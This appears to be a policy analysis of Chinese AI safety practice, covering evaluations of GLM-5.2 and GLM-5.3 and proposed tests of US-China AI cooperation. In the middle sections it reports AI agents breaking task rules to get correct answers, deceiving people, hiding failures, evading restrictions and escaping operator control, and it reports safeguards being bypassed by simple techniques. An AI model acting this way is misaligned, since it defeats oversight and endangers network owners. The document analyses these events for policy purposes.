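Leading American developers usually release a system card with each major model. The card describes the company's tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. It also reports how well the safeguards worked and whether the model reached any of the company's own danger thresholds.

Zhipu published much less when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the American centre's results with Zhipu's. Zhipu reported results for coding but none for hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

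Zhipu disclosed more about GLM-5.3 two months later. In a section of the model card headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", it wrote that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than it expected (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Zhipu reported that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4.

This is useful to anyone deciding how to defend a network. It is also good advertising, because companies that look for software flaws want a model with a high score. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Outsiders soon tested whether these safeguards worked.

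### What outside testers found

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model scored 21 per cent of the available points on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI then tried 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for defeating safeguards. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks and didn't say why, it refused none of them.

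The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes of how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

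The most detailed results for GLM-5.3 come from private companies. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular, an AI security research firm, gave the model 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result so far for an open-weight model in Irregular's testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

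Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models when their safeguards were on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has called for limits on Chinese AI, so its results call for more caution than a government institute's. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused nothing.

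| Model | Tester | Hacking ability | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21 per cent on ExploitBench | Stopped most openly malicious requests, but none of ten attack-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32 per cent on ExploitBench; one full network attack in ten attempts | Did not prevent offensive tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Three of 13 scenarios | Refused nothing |
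| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos | Failed in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts to bypass them |

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. The violation was minor, but it bears on loss of control because an agent that breaks rules to finish a task becomes more dangerous as it gets better at hacking.

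The Straits Times also cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies have. American developers' more detailed safety documents did not prevent those escapes.

### The two-week delay

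Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got access first. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

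Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard (*China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*) that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. He is not a neutral judge, because his organisation later wrote the open-weight framework with Zhipu, which uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. However, no earlier case has come to light.

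Zhipu probably lost very little from the delay, which lasted only two weeks. The company presented the model as a rival to Mythos, which Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations, so customers could infer from a warning that the model was nearly as dangerous as Mythos that it was also nearly as good. Zhipu had good reason to care about such publicity because it had listed in Hong Kong in January and announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai.

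The delay still gave defenders two weeks to use the model before attackers could download it, and it set a precedent that other Chinese developers will find harder to ignore. But the precautions could not last. Zhipu said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which it can enforce only on its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the company's guardrails temporary, in contrast to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the most capable models for such work.

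The licence may add a little protection. According to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, some large companies that offer the model as a service must pass a security review by Zhipu. But accounts of the licence contradict each other, and a criminal running a private copy would ignore it anyway.

Permanently withholding the weights would have been a costly signal, but no Chinese developer is known to have done that because of a catastrophic risk. Zhipu argues against it on the grounds that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong tools too. This argument has some merit, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. It would be much weaker for a model that helped people make biological weapons, because defenders can't protect people from such weapons as quickly as they can fix a program.

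### Do weaker models need fewer safeguards?

Defenders of the Chinese companies can reply that their models needed less protection because they were behind the frontier. An attacker gains little from a new model if better ones are already available. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning. They recommend only light measures for open models well below the frontier, standardised tests for those that match it, and the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for those that exceed it.

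The best estimate of the gap comes from the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which put two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks.

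GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack that the institute describes, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. The headline range therefore probably understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was. The institute also warned that it had not tried to get the best performance from the open models, and that the results apply only to hacking.

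The reply is fairly convincing for these two models, because they had roughly the same capabilities as models American companies had been selling since the winter. But an attacker using the American models faced monitoring and could lose access. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

The reply fails once an open model reaches a level at which American developers restricted access. The danger to a hospital's network depends on what the attacker's model can do, not on whether a better model exists elsewhere. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Chinese developers reached roughly the same level in hacking with GLM-5.3. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because Zhipu's figure for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's,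 but GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos in Anthropic's own tests.

GLM-5.3 was somewhat safer to release in August than it would have been in April. Fasano and colleagues report that by August, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fixing most of these flaws would have reduced the harm GLM-5.3 could do. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and a capable model can look for new flaws.

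CAISI estimated in September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, so the gap has not widened. When an American company restricts a dangerous model, a Chinese developer can therefore expect to face the same decision within about half a year. That gives the developer time to prepare tests and safeguards, and makes it harder to claim to have been surprised.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the gap for these models on biological weapons or loss of control, so it is unclear whether the reply still holds for those risks.

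### The verdicts

Chinese companies made safety commitments, as predicted. This is almost no evidence for the partnership view, because a voluntary pledge without penalties is easy for a company to make, and all three accounts of Chinese motives predict that companies would sign one.

The prediction that Chinese AI companies would adopt safety frameworks came partly true. Zhipu helped write a serious framework but did not commit to following it.

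The prediction about published tests also **came true in part**. Zhipu reported hacking results for GLM-5.3 after reporting none for GLM-5.2, and Shanghai AI Lab has tested for a wider range of dangers. These examples don't show that developers routinely test their own models and publish the results before release.

The expectation that a developer would change a release because of a catastrophic risk came true in part. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, then published them with safeguards that failed.

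Prediction 4, which requires at least nine of the 17 signatories to publish a framework and report tests under it, **cannot yet be judged**. It has probably failed, because Zhipu is the only signatory documented as having helped write a framework, but confirming this would require checking all 17 companies' documents. The criterion is stricter than the pledge, which never required companies to publish a framework. If the companies' reports to CAICT counted as compliance, the prediction might have come true.

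The companies made most of these choices, and Washington had no say in what Zhipu published. Beijing could have required frameworks or stopped the release of GLM-5.3, and as far as is known it did neither. Like the missing state rules, this inaction is only weak evidence against the middle version of the partnership view, because Washington has not banned dangerous open releases either. The growth-first account fits the record best, since Zhipu took precautions that delayed the release by two weeks but none that would have meant giving it up. The delay is weak evidence of real concern inside one company, and very little evidence about the government unless officials asked for it.

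## What observations would count against the partnership view?

The partnership view would be damaged most if Beijing refused a reciprocal measure that was plainly useful for safety and required only a small concession, while Washington was offering it. For example, if China would not say who answers the incident channel, even the modest version of the view would be hard to defend. Refusing measures that require larger concessions would count against the middle and demanding versions, but only if the United States had accepted the same concessions.

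### What advocates have said about failure

Advocates have described success in much more detail than failure. Sheehan comes closest to stating a failure condition when he advises walking away if Chinese officials want only to trade safety measures for chips. He reasons that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government will not put into a half-hearted concession. He does not say how many sessions of bargaining would justify walking away.

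In his "AI safety in parallel", contact between the two countries is meant to make both countries' AI systems safer and to tell each government more about the other's precautions. If the exchanges work, outside testers should eventually find that new Chinese models resist misuse better than GLM-5.3 did. Zhipu might improve its safeguards for its own reasons, so better results would not prove that the talks had helped. But if testers found no improvement after a year or two of exchanges, that would suggest the talks were not working.

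The second aim is harder for outsiders to check. Sheehan thinks it often becomes "abundantly clear" during a dialogue whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, but mainly to the participants.

At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan said good outcomes for the next round of talks would be a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan hoped for both and thought them feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Neither is known to have happened by 4 December. The article does not report what either man would conclude if the talks produced neither.

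Experts told VOA that a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would make the November meeting a success. A government with almost any motive could meet this lower standard, though it may be a sensible goal for diplomats.

The most useful design comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the think tank IAPS. They take as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. From such precedents they conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and gives both sides something of practical or strategic value. Their version would have four jobs:

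- agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents
- exchange information routinely
- set procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- review each incident afterwards.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Such a dialogue would be failing if it met only around summits, or if trade disputes took over its agenda. The scope of the present arrangement is already a weakness. United Daily News reported that the two sides were preparing the 27 November session within their trade consultations. Both governments chose that arrangement, so it is not evidence against Beijing in particular.

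In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh add that both governments need to see roughly the same danger. Otherwise the less worried government can demand something in return for taking part, as they say China has done with earlier mechanisms.

### Eight tests

The tests below turn these conditions into checkable results. The deadlines and thresholds are judgement calls, and no advocate has agreed to them. A failed test should count against the partnership view only to the extent that failure was more likely under the rival explanations than under the partnership view.

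| Version | What to watch | Deadline | What would count against the view | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1. Regular sessions | 30 June 2027 | Fewer than two sessions since New York, because Beijing turned down or cancelled dates | Statements from the US Treasury and China's Commerce Ministry |
| Modest | 2. Rules for the incident channel | 30 June 2027 | Beijing has not named an office or agreed to a written threshold for reporting, though Washington was ready to do both | Texts from the White House and China's Foreign Ministry |
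| Modest | 3. A serious dispute over Taiwan or chips | 31 December 2027 | Beijing suspends the AI talks for more than 90 days while trade talks continue | Official statements and reports of cancelled meetings |
| Middle | 4. A serious incident abroad involving a Chinese AI system | 31 December 2027 | Beijing knows of it for seven days without telling Washington | US statements, and reports from victims and security firms |
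| Middle | 5. A binding test before release | Twelve months after Washington makes one compulsory | China has no compulsory test for the same danger | Chinese regulations and mandatory standards |
| Middle | 6. A Chinese model that its developer's own tests rate too dangerous to release | 31 December 2027 | The developer publishes the weights and regulators do nothing | Model cards, test reports and download sites |
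| Demanding | 7. An American offer of a joint limit with inspections | Six months after the offer | Beijing rejects every form of inspection in China | The text of the offer and the Chinese reply |
| Demanding | 8. A Chinese proposal for a joint limit | 31 December 2027 | Beijing has proposed nothing that foreigners could check inside China | Foreign Ministry papers and UN documents |

### Will Beijing keep talking?

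Who attends regular sessions matters as well as how often they take place. Under the bargaining explanation, Beijing would send trade officials, show most interest shortly before American decisions on chips, and lose interest once Washington had refused. A government worried about accidents would send people who test models and keep sending them after a refusal. According to United Daily News, the two sides agreed in September to hold the next round in the fourth quarter, so a session in late December would still meet that deadline.

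The incident channel needs a written threshold. Elmgren and Koh would cover events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude gradual problems and attacks that clearly come from a state. Paul Triolo told VOA that the likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission, which is a lower threshold. Either would do for the test. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, has asked for much the same thing, arguing in an article copied by 华尔街见闻 that the arrangement cannot remain a verbal promise.

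If Beijing is bargaining, we would expect it to announce a channel readily and then hold back the details to trade later. Slow officials would cause the same delay, so delay alone is weak evidence. A demand for chips in return for naming an office would be much stronger evidence of bargaining. It would also be a change from September, when chip controls were not part of the American proposal that Beijing accepted within the week (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

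Past disputes suggest what failing the third test would look like. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation. Elmgren and Koh report that China also left the defence telephone link dormant, both then and during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. If Beijing sees AI talks mainly as a favour to Washington, it would probably suspend them early in the next crisis. If it stopped the trade talks but kept answering the incident channel, that would strongly support the partnership view.

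The dispute over remote access to chips may already be such a case. On 19 November, China's Commerce Ministry said it firmly opposed recent American restrictions but wanted to strengthen communication through the trade council, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. The farm trade talks went ahead the following week. If it emerges that Beijing called off the 27 November session over chips and has not rescheduled it by 25 February 2027, the modest version of the partnership view fails this test.

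### Will it accept costs?

The fourth test belongs to the middle version because reporting an accident caused by a Chinese system would embarrass Beijing and might expose a weakness. The bargaining explanation predicts that Beijing will complain quickly about American agents and say nothing about Chinese ones, so a fair count would include incidents on both sides. If Washington hid its own accidents, Chinese silence would be much weaker evidence. An empty record would not prove concealment, since there may have been nothing to report.

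Beijing also has to hear about an accident before it can report it. DonanımHaber's Turkish summary of a forum in Hong Kong, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. A domestic rule like that would make it much harder for officials to claim later that nobody had told them.

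The fifth test, on compulsory testing, may never apply, because the middle version of the partnership view is only that China will act if others do, and Washington does not require such testing. If Beijing acted first, it would exceed that prediction, and the view would deserve full credit. Abiri has proposed in Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, so the subject can at least be discussed publicly in China.

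Under the bargaining explanation, Beijing would offer a testing rule as part of a deal, or adopt one and not enforce it. The growth-first account predicts a rule with exemptions for China's leading developers. Wen Gao's remarks at the Hong Kong forum show how officials who care most about growth might still accept a serious rule. DonanımHaber reports him as saying that development matters more than anything else, but he would restrict systems that can exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Such a rule would not affect most of the industry. If Beijing refused it after Washington had adopted one, that would count more heavily against the partnership view than refusing a general slowdown.

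A developer could escape the sixth test by never rating its own model as dangerous, so results from Shanghai AI Lab, or from the British and American institutes, should also count if they show that a model has crossed the developer's stated threshold. A company may also withhold weights simply to make more money, so withholding them doesn't by itself show a safety motive. The evidence for one would be stronger if the company also blocked the dangerous ability on its own paid service, including for Chinese customers. If the bargaining explanation is right, Beijing would keep such a model from foreigners while Chinese companies went on using it. The middle version is about reciprocal restraint, so a Chinese release could count strongly against it only if American developers of open models worked under the same rule.

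### Would it let inspectors in?

Nobody can run the seventh test until Washington offers a limit with inspections. A Chinese government that was mainly bargaining would probably welcome the limit in principle, delay the inspections and ask for an end to chip controls first. A sincere government might also hesitate, because inspectors in a data centre could learn commercial and military secrets. A counter-offer with less intrusive checks should therefore not count as a refusal.

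Two governments could both fear AI and still fail to agree. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control is not yet a suitable framework for AI. He said the two countries see the risks differently and the data such negotiations need is lacking. If he is right, a Chinese refusal in 2027 would be moderate evidence against the demanding version of the partnership view, and a refusal after several years of shared testing would be much stronger evidence.

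The eighth test is what Beijing would propose on its own. A government seeking status would readily propose a limit that nobody could check, so only a proposal with checks inside China would support the partnership view. The absence of such a proposal would count only slightly against the demanding version of that view, because Chinese officials may see no point in drafting one while Trump is opposed.

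### Defences that could explain away any result

Advocates can answer almost any bad result by saying that it is too early to judge, that Washington was to blame, or that the real progress is confidential. Each reply is sometimes correct, but if advocates can always fall back on one of them, no evidence could change their view.

The reply that "it is too early" is fair when a deadline has not passed or the work is hard. Nobody yet has a reliable test for loss of control, so a Chinese regulator without one may be waiting for the science. The reply is much weaker for tasks such as putting staff on a communication line. Beijing took WAICO from a proposal to a signed agreement in a year, and it made rules on AI companions binding ten months after Framework 2.0 warned about emotional dependence. Anyone who says it is too early should be willing to say when it will no longer be. An advocate who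 lets that date pass and chooses a later one without pointing to a new obstacle is making an excuse.

Blaming Washington is fair where the United States could have prevented an outcome alone and probably would have. A treaty is the obvious example, given Trump's opposition to international rules on AI. But Washington can't be blamed for decisions Beijing makes at home. For example, no American official can stop China's internet regulator from adding biological weapons to its compulsory tests.

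Chip controls are a harder case. Suppose Beijing cancelled an AI safety session to protest against a new chip rule. Even if Washington had provoked the cancellation, as an advocate could fairly say, it would support most of what the sceptics claim, because it would mean that Beijing's willingness to discuss a shared danger depends on its access to chips. One cancelled meeting might only be a brief show of anger. If Beijing stayed away until Washington eased the rule and then came straight back, the bargaining explanation would fit better than the partnership view.

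Confidentiality justifies withholding only some information about progress. Governments can't publish details of unfixed software flaws, and Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. But the name of an office or the date of a meeting gives an attacker nothing useful. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Bessent himself spoke publicly about exchanging testing methods before the Shenzhen summit.

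Real cooperation in private should also produce public evidence within about a year. Chinese developers might start reporting results from tests they had not used before, or American officials might describe the exchanges to Congress. If no such evidence appears, the claim of secret progress deserves little weight. Secrecy can hide failed meetings as easily as successful ones, so we have no reason to assume that the hidden evidence favours China.

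### When sceptics call everything cosmetic

Sceptics have a similar habit of dismissing each Chinese step as cosmetic, and they are often right. A company risks almost nothing by signing a voluntary pledge with no penalty, and CnAISDA still has no known staff or budget of its own. A new law could be cosmetic too if no regulator enforced it. A step is cosmetic if developers and officials would have acted the same way without it.

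The sceptics' objection becomes an excuse if no possible step would satisfy them, so they should say in advance what would, just as advocates should give dates for their predictions. One reasonable standard is that, within a year of a new safety rule, regulators block or substantially delay at least one important Chinese model because of a catastrophic risk. The developer would then lose money and perhaps its lead over competitors. A sceptic could still argue that Beijing had acted to keep know-how at home, but in that case Chinese companies would keep using the model, whereas a safety motive would lead to restrictions on them as well.

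Sceptics can also demand too much. At the Hong Kong forum, Chinese advisers rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Many American officials also reject a slowdown. The Chinese refusal is evidence against a joint slowdown, but it doesn't show that Gong's proposal for compulsory incident reports is cosmetic.

### The first date to watch

Trump and Xi have an early chance to supply some of this evidence at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. They are expected to hold a one-to-one meeting there, their fourth since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, which cites the Associated Press. The most useful evidence would be whether the 27 November session took place, and either who attended or who cancelled it.

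The two governments could also put the Shenzhen understanding on military AI into writing. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that nobody has explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A joint text that answered this would support the modest version and give the demanding version its first precise limit to build on, although neither side could yet verify the other's compliance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that a key measure of success was whether the leaders' earlier agreements became working arrangements. By that measure, another general promise to keep AI under human control would add almost nothing.

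It would count against the partnership view if Xi used the Miami meeting to make the next AI session, or the opening of the incident channel, conditional on lifting export controls. A complaint about the controls alone would not, because chips will probably come up whatever Beijing thinks about AI risk. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and The Standard (2026) reported that on 30 November Washington warned American companies that new Chinese rules were making China "a riskier place to do business". If neither government mentions AI at all, that will be weak evidence, since either leader could have kept it off a crowded agenda.
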